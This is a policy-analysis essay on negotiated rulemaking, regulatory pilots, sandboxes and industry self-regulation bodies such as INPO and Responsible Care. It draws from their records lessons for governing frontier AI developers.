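Harter was right about the timing of at least one rule. The EPA's negotiators had finished discussing leaks from chemical equipment in 1990, but Congress then amended the Clean Air Act, and the agency made their agreement part of a much larger rule published in 1994. It seems unfair to blame the negotiation for that delay. Without this rule, the average time for the EPA's negotiations falls from 1,013 days to 940, which improves the case for negotiation a little. But new laws delay ordinary rules too, as Coglianese pointed out, and the comparison group still includes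 those delays.

Harter was wrong to tell Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged in court a negotiated rule that the agency issued intact, because outsiders had challenged rules that the negotiators themselves accepted. A better defense of negotiated rulemaking is that a lawsuit need not mean that the negotiation failed. The deadlines for suing are short, so organizations often file just to preserve their right to challenge a rule while they talk to the agency. The American Water Works Association sued over a rule on collecting data about drinking water, then withdrew a few months later when the EPA seemed willing to consider its concerns. Judges decided only two of the six cases, and they upheld one rule entirely and most of the other.

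This defense is sound, but it applies equally to ordinary rules. Judges decided only 29 percent of the challenges to EPA rules filed in the main appeals court between 1979 and 1990. Lawsuit counts are therefore a crude measure of conflict under both procedures, but they still provide no evidence that negotiation reduced it.

Harter's last and most important claim was that negotiated rules tend to be stricter yet cheaper to carry out, because the people they affect contribute practical knowledge. If that were true, it would outweigh a few extra months and some lawsuits. Coglianese replied that Harter had no credible evidence for it. According to Schuck and Kochevar, Harter relied on Kerwin and Langbein's research, which asked participants for their opinions.

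### What participants thought

Kerwin and Langbein interviewed 101 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations, and later about 50 who had taken part in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein (2000) summarize the results in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. Compared with participants in the ordinary rulemakings, those in the negotiations said they had learned more and were more satisfied, and they rated the rules higher in quality. This was true of business, environmental groups and government.

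People rated the process more highly when they thought the rule benefited their organization, but negotiators remained more satisfied even after the researchers allowed for this. Freeman and Langbein call this a legitimacy benefit and argue that it matters more than saving time, because people are more likely to accept a rule when they have had a real chance to shape it.

The interviews have some weaknesses. Seven of the eight negotiations had succeeded, and only six of the 101 interviews were about the one that failed. The researchers dropped the contentious farmworker negotiation because they had trouble finding its participants. In a preliminary draft of the second study, which Coglianese cites, about 85 percent of negotiators said the benefits of taking part at least equaled the costs, compared with 76 percent of participants in ordinary rulemakings, but the difference was not significant.

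Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiated rulemaking enables no more capture than notice and comment does. Participants said that the EPA responded to them about equally under both procedures. When asked who had too much influence, they most often named the EPA itself and big business, again under both.

That is somewhat reassuring, but it is the judgment of people who took part. About a third of the negotiators said that at least one affected interest was missing from the negotiations, and we can't learn from the interviews what the missing parties thought. Negotiators can all be satisfied with a deal that shifts burdens onto people who weren't included. If developers and officials both liked a rule on testing AI models, we would still need to know whether the tests caught dangerous models.

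Negotiation also took up a larger share of small groups' resources. Organizations devoted an average of 26 percent of their available resources to a negotiation while it lasted, but environmental groups devoted 50 percent. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, said that he spent 30 full days negotiating a rule on wood stoves and would probably have spent three days writing comments on it. Freeman and Langbein found no sign that poorer groups got worse results, though a group that puts half its resources into one rule has less left for others.

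### The wood-stove objection

The wood-stove rule looks like a success by the usual measures of speed and litigation. The EPA finished it in 749 days, and Coglianese found no lawsuit against it. But in 1987 the legal scholar William Funk used the rule to argue that negotiation undermines the search for the public interest.

An agency is supposed to work out from the evidence how best to serve the goal Congress has set. Funk argued that the wood-stove negotiators instead used data as bargaining chips. They settled on numbers everyone could accept, and the EPA then published a technical justification, which Funk called a "fictional narrative". In a later article, he wrote that in negotiated rulemaking "the facts don't matter as long as everyone is happy."

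Schuck and Kochevar reply that agencies also bargain with interest groups in ordinary rulemaking, but less openly. This is a fair point, and it fits the evidence that business influences rules made through notice and comment. They also argue that public comments and judicial review would expose a negotiated rule that disregarded the public interest.

The second reply is weaker than it looks because judges review a rule only if somebody sues. Every party to the wood-stove agreement except the EPA promised not to sue if the final rule matched the deal. When all the organized interests have signed, there may be nobody left with both the money and the motive to sue. A lack of lawsuits could then mean either that the rule was good or that the negotiators had divided the benefits among themselves.

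However, Funk did not show that the wood-stove rule was too weak. The EPA estimated that owners of cleaner stoves would save more on firewood and chimney cleaning than they paid in higher stove prices. This suggests that the rule was better than no rule, but not that it was strict enough. His objection is best understood as a warning that negotiation can weaken a rule in ways that don't show up in court records.

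The danger may be greater for AI. Officials who negotiate a limit on smoke can at least measure the smoke, but if the negotiators of an AI rule compromise between two proposed thresholds for dangerous capabilities, officials might have no independent measurement to show whether the compromise was a bad one.

### Why agencies seldom negotiate now

Agencies set up 63 negotiating committees from 1991 to 1999, or about seven a year. The rate fell to about three a year from 2000 to 2007, and to about two and a half a year from 2008 to April 2013. Most of the later committees existed only because Congress had ordered them. Statutes required 11 of the 13 committees announced from 2008 to April 2013, compared with 37 percent of those in the 1990s.

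Schuck and Kochevar discuss several explanations for the decline. Negotiation has high upfront costs. ACUS, which had promoted it and trained agencies to use it, was closed from 1995 to 2010. Academics lost their early enthusiasm, and the White House office that reviews regulations gave little support. Agencies also found they could learn much of what they needed from workshops and informal meetings.

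Many companies prefer informal meetings too. Siegler describes an "improved" version of ordinary rulemaking, in which the oil industry met EPA staff separately, gave them data and discussed drafts before the agency proposed a rule. The agency kept written summaries in the public record. It used this approach for rules on refineries, ship loading and gasoline distribution, and met all three deadlines. Only the gasoline rule led to a lawsuit, which was settled.

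Private meetings with a company take fewer resources than a committee, but they remove the committee's main protection, which is the presence of someone with both the knowledge and the incentive to contradict the company. An AI agency that dropped formal negotiation to save resources could easily end up meeting privately with developers instead, so a decline in the formal procedure does not necessarily mean a decline in co-design.

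The Department of Education is the main agency that has had to keep negotiating, because Congress requires it for various rules on student aid and schools. The results have been mixed. The department reported in 1994 that negotiation had saved it no significant time, and trade schools and loan companies sued over several of its early negotiated rules. For one set of higher education rules, the department gave the committee its own draft at the start, so outsiders did less of the initial writing.

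The department also had to negotiate rules under the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 law on school standards and testing. Its committee included representatives of business, parents, migrant children and students with disabilities. Four nonprofit organizations and a parent sued over the committee's membership, but the courts eventually dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Schuck and Kochevar argue that the subject was too broad and too political for bargaining. They say the members did not have clearly opposed interests that they could trade, so the committee resembled a small political convention.

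### When negotiation worked

Schuck and Kochevar conclude that negotiation works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties who have well-defined, conflicting interests and are willing to make concessions. Their example of success is the relicensing of four dams that International Paper owned on a river in Maine, which produced a license rather than a rule but served much the same purpose. The company, environmental groups, the state, and federal regulators met repeatedly from 1994 to 1997, collected data together, and agreed on detailed conditions for running the dams.

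The EPA also negotiated outside the formal procedure in the dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon, and there the parties reached full agreement. The agency had proposed that a nearby power plant cut its sulfur emissions by 70 percent, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90 percent, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks in 1991, they and the plant's owners settled on 90 percent, averaged over a year. The environmental groups got a deeper cut than the EPA had proposed, and the owners got more freedom in how to achieve it. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not taken part in the talks. They sued, but the court upheld the rule.

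Negotiators on asbestos in schools reached only a limited agreement. An asbestos industry association signed it but then sued, partly because the EPA had not defined a safe level of exposure. The court upheld that rule as well. After one party walked out of the farmworker negotiation, the EPA had to finish the rule without full consensus. Farmers and workers were still fighting over it years later.

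These cases support Harter's original advice that agencies should not negotiate when a party would have to give up a fundamental value. They also show why the agency has to identify everyone who will bear the rule's costs, since a single excluded group can challenge an agreed rule in court.

AI rules meet some of these conditions. There are few frontier developers, and officials know who they are. A committee might do well on a narrow question, such as what an incident report should contain or which changes to a model require new tests. It would probably do badly on whether developers may release models with dangerous capabilities, because that question affects almost everyone and some parties would reject any compromise.

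The parties also need a reason to settle. In the Grand Canyon case, the EPA had already proposed a rule that satisfied neither side, so both could gain by negotiating a better one. If the alternative to a deal is no rule, an AI developer that dislikes regulation can wait for the talks to fail.

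## Does piloting rules with companies and then revising them work?

Officials can let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, compare the results, and then revise the rule, whereas a negotiating committee has to agree on a text before anyone has tried it. Piloting is good in theory, but its record is weak. Two ambitious US programs in the 1990s produced many projects but few changes to national rules. European officials have tightened several environmental rules after seeing how they worked, though this often took more than a decade. AI pilots in Singapore and Spain have led to guidance for companies, which is useful but much less than the theory predicts.

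### Experimentalist governance

Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, call the full version of this idea experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside parties, set provisional goals and decide how to measure progress.
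2. The local bodies, which may be national regulators or companies, choose their own means.
3. In return, they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare those results with what other methods achieved.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measurements and the procedures.

Suppose a law required developers to stop their AI models from giving useful help with biological weapons. One developer might filter its training data, while another might monitor users' requests. Each would report how often outside testers got dangerous help from its model. Officials could then compare the figures and require the better method, or find that neither was good enough.

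Most pilots lack a common set of measurements. If every company measures something different, officials will end up with anecdotes and no way to tell which method worked.

### When nobody knows the answer

The model of biased advice assumes that the developer already knows the right rule. Experimentalist governance is instead meant for cases where policymakers recognize that they don't know how to achieve their goals, and where power is spread widely enough that nobody can impose a solution without considering the others' views (Sabel and Zeitlin, *Learning from Difference*, 2007). If both conditions hold, the parties have a reason to look for a solution together instead of bargaining over who gets what.

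AI safety testing partly meets the first condition, because neither officials nor developers know how to test reliably for every dangerous capability. But a developer knows more than officials do about how its own unreleased model has recently performed, so on questions like that officials again face the problem of biased advice.

The second condition is more doubtful, because a developer that can wait for the talks to fail has more power than its one seat suggests.

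Sabel and Zeitlin want officials with discretion to explain their choices to peers who know enough to judge them. In most of their European examples, those peers are other countries' regulators. A frontier developer's closest peers are its competitors, who could spot a weak safety test but might prefer that nobody have to run a stronger one. Peer review for AI would therefore need some reviewers from outside the industry.

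### How a penalty default discourages stalling

Sabel and Zeitlin's answer to stalling is the penalty default, a harsh rule that applies automatically if the parties fail to agree on or carry out something better. They took the idea from Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who introduced it in 1989 to explain contract law. If a seller who breaks a contract has to pay only for losses it could have foreseen, a buyer who would suffer unusually large losses has a reason to warn the seller in advance. Most buyers and sellers might have preferred a different rule, but this one gets the buyer to share information it would otherwise have kept to itself.

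The same reasoning applies to a developer that has found a weakness in its own safety tests. If revealing the weakness would lead officials to write a rule that costs the developer $5 million, and stalling would mean no rule and no cost, the developer would stall. But if failed talks triggered a temporary ban on new models that would cost it $20 million, revealing the weakness would be cheaper than stalling.

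However, the developer has to believe that officials would enforce the ban. If it puts the chance at one in five, stalling has an expected cost of $4 million, and it will stall again. In this example, the threat works only if the developer thinks the chance is above one in four.

Sabel and Zeitlin's main example is the Florence Forum, which the European Commission set up in 1998 to help create a single electricity market. National regulators, ministries, grid operators, energy traders and consumer groups met twice a year to work out common rules. When the talks risked stalling, the Commission sometimes threatened to use its powers over competition, mergers and state subsidies. A company that obstructed the talks could do worse under competition law than under a compromise. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, the Commission's power to propose and make rules also encouraged cooperation, especially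 on charges for sending electricity across borders, where the parties feared the effects of an imposed rule.

Other scholars see this as ordinary bargaining between parties who know the government could write the rules itself. Sabel and Zeitlin argue instead that the Commission could not have taken over the Forum's work, because competition law deals with cases one at a time, after the event, and can't supply detailed technical rules. They think the parties feared a Commission takeover because it would have been unworkable.

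An unworkable rule would probably hurt the public as well as the companies, so companies may doubt that officials would apply it, a problem their account does not fully solve. The Commission's threats were believable partly because it already had the powers and used them in other industries. A government that threatened to halt all new AI models while hoping those models would help its economy would be less believable. A smaller penalty, such as mandatory outside testing at the developer's expense, might work better because officials would be more willing to impose it.

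### Project XL

The EPA announced Project XL in 1995. A company could ask for relief from particular environmental rules if it promised better results than full compliance would have achieved. Local people and environmental groups also had to be involved. The EPA (1997) described the wider use of successful ideas as the program's "ultimate objective".

Reaching an agreement was expensive. *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 1999) surveyed people involved in 11 projects and found an average cost of more than $450,000 per project. The final report on the same research, *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL* (Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues), gives an average of $460,000, with $350,000 for the company and $110,000 for the EPA's regional office. This total excludes the costs to EPA headquarters.

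About half of the expense came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Talks with local groups, which people often blamed, made up only about a fifth. Participants complained most about unclear guidance on what counted as "superior environmental performance" and about poor coordination between EPA offices.

The more ambitious proposals also cost more. Every project in the expensive group either covered several facilities or asked to change production without a new air permit each time, in return for accepting a cap on total emissions. None of the cheaper projects asked for that freedom, and only one covered several facilities. This is only suggestive with a sample of 11, but it is a bad sign for a program meant to find new ideas. Nearly all the companies were large, as Krupnick and colleagues had expected given the high fixed cost.

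Wiessner (2002), in *Regulatory Innovation*, describes three pilots in Minnesota from the viewpoint of an environmental group that took part in all of them. The manufacturer 3M wanted credit for pollution controls it had already adopted voluntarily, and refused to give an enforceable guarantee of superior performance. The EPA would not accept past improvements in place of future performance. After the participants had spent thousands of hours on a permit for 3M's plant, the company withdrew because it could not wait any longer.

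Andersen, a window maker, asked for relief from only two federal rules, but its permit was expected to take more than four years. At least five organizations within the EPA had to consider a project. Andersen caused some of the delay by hesitating to share information that regulators might use against it. The third company, U.S. Filter, dropped half its proposal after its main customer bought its own treatment equipment instead of waiting.

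The EPA had planned for the process to take six months, but Andersen's took four years. That was longer than the average negotiated rulemaking, which was already slow compared with the pace of AI development.

Few of the results spread beyond the pilots. By February 2002 the EPA was reporting on 51 projects and counted more than 70 innovations it had tested. It stopped taking new proposals in January 2003. The clearest change to a national rule came from the failed 3M pilot, after which the EPA gave factories that coat magnetic tape another way to comply with limits on hazardous air pollution. A pilot at a Weyerhaeuser paper mill in Georgia also made it clearer that other mills could use an alternative method of pollution control, but the EPA's account describes that method as an option under the 1998 national rule.

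Krupnick and colleagues use an economic model to suggest one reason companies may be reluctant to develop ideas for general use. If competitors can copy an agreement without paying to negotiate it, each company would rather wait for another to go first. Limiting the benefits to participants removes that reason to wait, but gives them an advantage over their rivals. High negotiating costs also leave the regulator less room to demand better environmental results, because it has to offer larger savings to attract anyone.

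Blackman and Mazurek measured the cost of making the agreements but not how much pollution they prevented. Some completed projects may have been worth the money locally. But as a way of improving national rules, Project XL was slow and expensive for what it delivered.

### The Common Sense Initiative

From 1994 to 1998, the EPA tried working with whole industries through the Common Sense Initiative. Companies, officials and nongovernmental groups sought consensus on "cleaner, cheaper, and smarter" policies for six sectors: cars, computers and electronics, iron and steel, metal finishing, oil refining, and printing.

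Progress was slow at first. GAO's *Regulatory Reinvention* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the initiative had produced three formal recommendations in almost three years, and that none proposed the kind of change the EPA had expected. Of the 15 ongoing projects the auditors examined, 11 had no way to measure results, so nobody could tell whether those projects had reduced pollution or whether other sectors should copy them.

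The groups also disagreed about what consensus meant. GAO advised the EPA to clarify when its reform programs needed unanimous agreement, and the agency issued a paper on the subject in October 1997.

The pace then improved. Kerr, Greiner, Andersen and April's *Analysis and Evaluation of the EPA Common Sense Initiative* (1999), a consultants' evaluation that the EPA paid for, counted more than 40 projects and nearly 30 recommendations by the end. The evaluators called the initiative "extremely productive", but only four projects had led to recommended rule changes, which the EPA was then acting on. Participants told the evaluators that they had gradually stopped expecting far-reaching changes and adjusted their goals, though many still valued the trust they had built. The sectors with mostly small companies did best, so large companies are not always the main beneficiaries of such programs.

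In *Building Sector-Based Consensus*, however, Coglianese and Allen (2003) reviewed projects in all six sectors and judged the achievements to be "at best, quite modest". They partly blamed the consensus rule. When progress stalled, members avoided the harder questions and turned to training manuals and case studies, which nobody had much reason to oppose.

The two evaluations disagree less than they seem to. The consultants mostly counted projects and recommendations, while Coglianese and Allen asked whether regulation or technology had improved. The second question matters more for safety. An AI pilot run by consensus could easily produce a dozen guides to good documentation while avoiding the question of which models are too dangerous to release. *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* describes this as a general tendency in consensus-building to favor "tractability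 over importance".

### European rules that became stricter

The best evidence for revision comes from European environmental law. A 1985 directive required governments to assess the environmental effects of proposed projects, but gave them considerable flexibility. The European Commission had to report on the results every five years, and its reviews found that developers often failed to consider alternatives. A 1997 amendment made developers disclose the main alternatives they had studied and explain their choice. Changes in 1997 and 2003 also gave the public more information and earlier opportunities to take part, and a separate 2001 directive extended the approach from individual projects to broader plans.

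The directive's text clearly became stricter, but scholars dispute its effect. Sabel and Zeitlin quote one who ranked the directive among the worst-implemented environmental laws, and others who saw recent signs that assessments had swayed decisions against some projects.

A second directive, adopted in 2000, replaced seven detailed water laws with the broad goal of "good" water status by 2015. National officials worked out together how to measure it and revised their guidance as they learned. The procedure followed the theory closely, yet the European Environment Agency reported in 2018 that only about 40 percent of Europe's surface waters were in good ecological condition. This shows that a well-designed learning process can go on for a long time with poor results. It doesn't prove that the method failed, because farming, old dams and other pressures would have made the target hard to meet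 under any law.

The EU's rules for large industrial plants involve companies more directly. For each industry, a working group of national officials, companies and environmental organizations collects data from plants and drafts a reference document on the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. The document gives a range of emissions that plants using those techniques can achieve, and a new working group revises it periodically.

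At first, permitting authorities only had to take these documents into account, and many permits fell short of them. A 2010 directive made the ranges binding, with exceptions where the costs would be disproportionate. Authorities could still choose any point within a range, and the Commission later found that most set limits at the lenient end. In 2024 the EU amended the law to require authorities to set the strictest limits a plant can achieve.

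Drafting with industry produced usable technical documents here, but much of the leniency came later, when national authorities applied them. Lawmakers had to correct it 14 years after the ranges became binding. A jointly written AI standard that accepted anything from two days to two months of safety testing would encourage the same leniency, and most developers would presumably choose close to two days.

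### What financial sandboxes have shown

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016, in which selected companies could test new financial products on real customers under supervision. In 2020, Giulio Cornelli and three other economists found that companies that entered the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards than those that had not, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by about half. They thought the sandbox had reassured investors about the companies and reduced uncertainty about regulation.

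The study is good evidence that a sandbox can help young companies, so it is mildly reassuring about entrenchment. It is not evidence about safety, because investors care whether a product will get permission and make money, and a product can do both while harming its customers. The regulator also chose which companies to admit, so some might have attracted more funding anyway, although the researchers tried to allow for this. To judge an AI sandbox, we would want to know how often its products caused harm compared with similar products outside it.

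### Do supporters only count the successes?

Critics have accused supporters of experimentalist governance of exaggerating their best cases. Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen had praised several American environmental programs in an essay. Savitz replied in *Compensating Citizens* that the essay mischaracterized these programs. Wilson and Weltman argued in *Government's Job* that it overstated the programs' success and overlooked how much they depended on conventional regulation. In their own experience with cleanups, companies agreed to negotiate because citizens could threaten to demand government action.

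Wilson and Weltman's point about threats fits the theory, which relies on penalty defaults for the same reason. The complaint about selection is harder to answer, because a long list of places that use a method is not evidence that it works. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin describe how the European institutions were designed to work, but acknowledge that the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of their effectiveness.

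Another objection is that revision can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. A pilot may make loosening more likely, because compliance costs show up sooner than rare harms. Suppose 20 companies try a relaxed safety rule for a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in that time. There is an 82 percent chance that no serious accident will happen, but all 20 companies can report how much money they saved. If officials then extend the relaxed rule to 1,000 similar companies, they should expect about ten serious accidents a year.

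Supporters can reply that fixed rules are worse, because a rule written in ignorance may be too loose from the start, and without regular reviews nobody may notice. The European directives on environmental assessment and industrial plants both became stricter as officials learned how governments and companies had used the flexibility the directives gave them. *EU regulation between uniformity, differentiation, and experimentalism*, by Zeitlin and Rangoni, compares electricity and banking and concludes that a period of experimentation may be necessary before uniform rules can work where uncertainty is high and countries depend heavily on one another.

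Supporters could also say that the two American programs were not fair tests of the theory. If the talks failed, a company stayed under the ordinary rules, which it already knew how to work under. The Common Sense Initiative rarely measured results, and Project XL negotiated separately with each site. These are real departures from the theory, but if supporters exclude every failure because some element was missing, no case could count against it. The US experience at least shows that agencies find the full method hard to carry out, even with strong political backing.

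The reply is most convincing when a rule can get stricter without the companies' consent, as in Europe, where lawmakers could act on the reviews' findings. A minimum standard set by law would also help by limiting how far the rule could be loosened after a pilot that misleadingly showed few problems.

### AI sandboxes and testing pilots

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by August 2, 2026. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a national authority's supervision, following a plan they have agreed on. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act, though the company remains liable for any harm it causes. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned.

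A sandbox that opened on the deadline would have run for only four months by December 2026, too short a time for most projects to finish, let alone for lawmakers to respond. Spain started earlier. It chose 12 high-risk AI systems for a pilot in 2025 and used the pilot to publish guides on complying with the Act. The guides may make the law more workable, especially for small companies that can't afford specialist lawyers, but they did not change what it requires.

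Singapore's government ran a pilot that focused more directly on testing. In early 2025, its media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which the regulator set up, paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The participants tested working applications, in settings such as hospitals and banks, rather than the underlying models.

The organizers published the main lessons that May. Testers had to work out which risks mattered for each application, because they learned little from general benchmarks. They rarely found suitable test data and often had to create it. Testers who checked only an application's final answer could miss errors in earlier steps. Many used one AI model to grade another's answers, which saved time but needed careful human checking.

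These are sensible lessons, and officials would have struggled to learn them from written comments. The regulator used them in a draft voluntary guide to testing. But the pilot could not establish which testing method was best, because each pair worked on a different application with its own measure of success. It allowed discretion over means, the second element of experimentalist governance, but had little of the third. It also did not address the hardest questions about frontier models, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An application that summarizes medical records is much easier to test, and its owner has good commercial reasons to want it tested properly.

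A stronger pilot would give several frontier developers the same safety goal, let each choose its own method, and have independent testers measure all the models in the same way. Officials would also state in advance which results would lead them to tighten the rule, so that nobody could reinterpret a bad result afterwards. Developers have a reason to avoid such a comparison, since one of them would rank last. Officials would probably need a penalty default to get them to take part, and only an existing law can supply one. Laws that adopt developers' own safety plans could do so, as could the binding duties behind the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

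## How have industry-run safety and standards bodies performed?

When a pilot or negotiated rule gives companies freedom, someone has to check how they use it. In several industries, companies have done much of this checking themselves, through bodies they fund or employees who act for the regulator. The results range from good to disastrous, and were generally better where someone outside the company could inspect it and impose serious consequences for failure. The table compares five American cases.

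| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who could check compliance | What happened to violators | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute, with its members' help | Its inspectors and, separately, a federal regulator | Low rankings, dearer insurance, pressure to shut a plant | No US reactor has melted down since it began work |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | The industry's trade association | At first, only the companies themselves | Gentle pressure, no expulsions | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies |
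| American Petroleum Institute (offshore drilling) | The institute, which also lobbied for the industry | Federal inspectors | Penalties only where the government had adopted a standard | The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The federal aviation regulator | The regulator, relying heavily on Boeing employees | The regulator could refuse approval, but its managers sometimes overruled their experts | Two crashes killed 346 people |
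| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | The authority, with a federal agency's approval | The authority's examiners and the agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion | 7 percent of financial advisers had misconduct records |

### Why nuclear companies listened to their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, counted 27 members in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Members help develop the standards, but INPO decides, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO's staff inspect each plant with engineers from other companies.

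Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argued that INPO had been surprisingly successful. The title refers to the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when an accident at one could ruin the prospects of all the others. Each company therefore had a reason to care about the others' plants, and INPO used this shared interest to put pressure on companies in several ways.

Some of the pressure came from peers. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO gathers the companies' chief executives in a closed session every year and shows them a ranking from best performer to worst. The executives also hear inspectors' criticisms of their own plants in person, so they can't easily leave the problem to a safety department.

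Insurance gave the companies a financial reason to act. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal nuclear liability law, the owners of nuclear plants in effect insure one another, so a badly run plant puts every owner at risk. INPO's grade for a plant also influences what its owner pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential, but as a last resort it could tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a company that refused to improve. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, INPO had gone to the NRC twice, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

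If inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) find that a plant's operators are badly trained, the chief executive hears about it first. He or she then has to face executives from other companies with a low ranking, and the plant's insurance becomes more expensive. If nothing changes, INPO can go to the company's board. A stubborn company knows that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may step in next, so it is likely to give in earlier. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. Some members challenged its authority in the first five years, but INPO gained power after senior executives reviewed the dispute.

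No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence for INPO than it seems. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a critic who said the NRC itself had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50 percent. If that estimate was right, the industry had about an even chance of going 20 years without a severe accident even if nobody improved anything. There is also no comparison group, because every company that ran a plant joined INPO.

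The Project On Government Oversight also doubted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posed much of a threat to nuclear companies. It quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the official was right, either the threat of NRC action mattered less than Rees thought or companies feared it more than they needed to.

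Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably lead to stricter rules for all. But regulation shielded the nuclear companies from much economic competition, which made it easier for them to share lessons and criticize each other. An AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident, and AI developers don't insure one another. A closed-door ranking of developers might still embarrass the worst performer, but it would have weaker financial consequences.

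### A chemical industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

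The program had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and nobody else had to verify the grade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it never had.

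King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, could work through informal pressure alone. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their toxic chemical emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the program, but they were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

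The researchers compared each facility's pollution with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business, because comparing total pollution would have been unfair to large factories and to those making inherently dirty products. They measured pollution by adding up releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. A facility that released more than expected counted as dirty for its type. The researchers then compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

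Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to belong to the program. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half overall, but after the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members.

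The evidence is too weak to say that Responsible Care made its members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The gap in relative improvement was also no longer statistically significant under a method that allows for lasting differences between companies. Members were supposed to check on their suppliers and customers under the program's codes, so the program may also have helped non-members, which would hide some of its benefit. The study covers only routine pollution, so the program could have prevented accidents without affecting the results. Still, if the program had made members cut pollution much faster than their competitors, a study of this size should have found some sign of it.

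King and Lenox suggest that a code without checks can conceal which companies are careless. Before the program, outsiders could judge a company by how it responded to public pressure. Afterwards every member could point to the same code, so a careless company got some of the reputation of a careful one. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed emissions and not what managers were thinking.

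The association later made the program stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the program.

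A voluntary AI safety pledge could easily produce the same smoke screen, and it might be harder to detect because AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the government made both report releases of the same chemicals. If only the developers that sign a pledge report safety incidents, and each defines an incident differently, nobody will be able to repeat the study for AI.

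### An oil lobby that wrote drilling standards

On April 20, 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the well released more than four million barrels of oil. A presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reported in January 2011 that the disaster had been preventable. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and thought these mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry.

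The commission also criticized the American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association that had sued over the gasoline rules in the 1990s and had a dominant role in writing safety standards for drilling. ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission* quotes the commission's conclusion that API's reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate". API regularly resisted rules that regulators believed would make drilling safer, because those rules might also make it more expensive. Federal regulators had relied on API's standards, so the commission thought the standards' shortcomings had undermined the whole federal regulatory system.

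API replied that the commission had done a "great disservice" to the industry's workers by judging an entire industry on one incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). This is a reasonable objection to some of what the commission said, because we can't infer from one blowout how often drilling goes wrong. But it does little to answer the criticism of API, which was based on many meetings with the industry and on how API had repeatedly behaved towards regulators.

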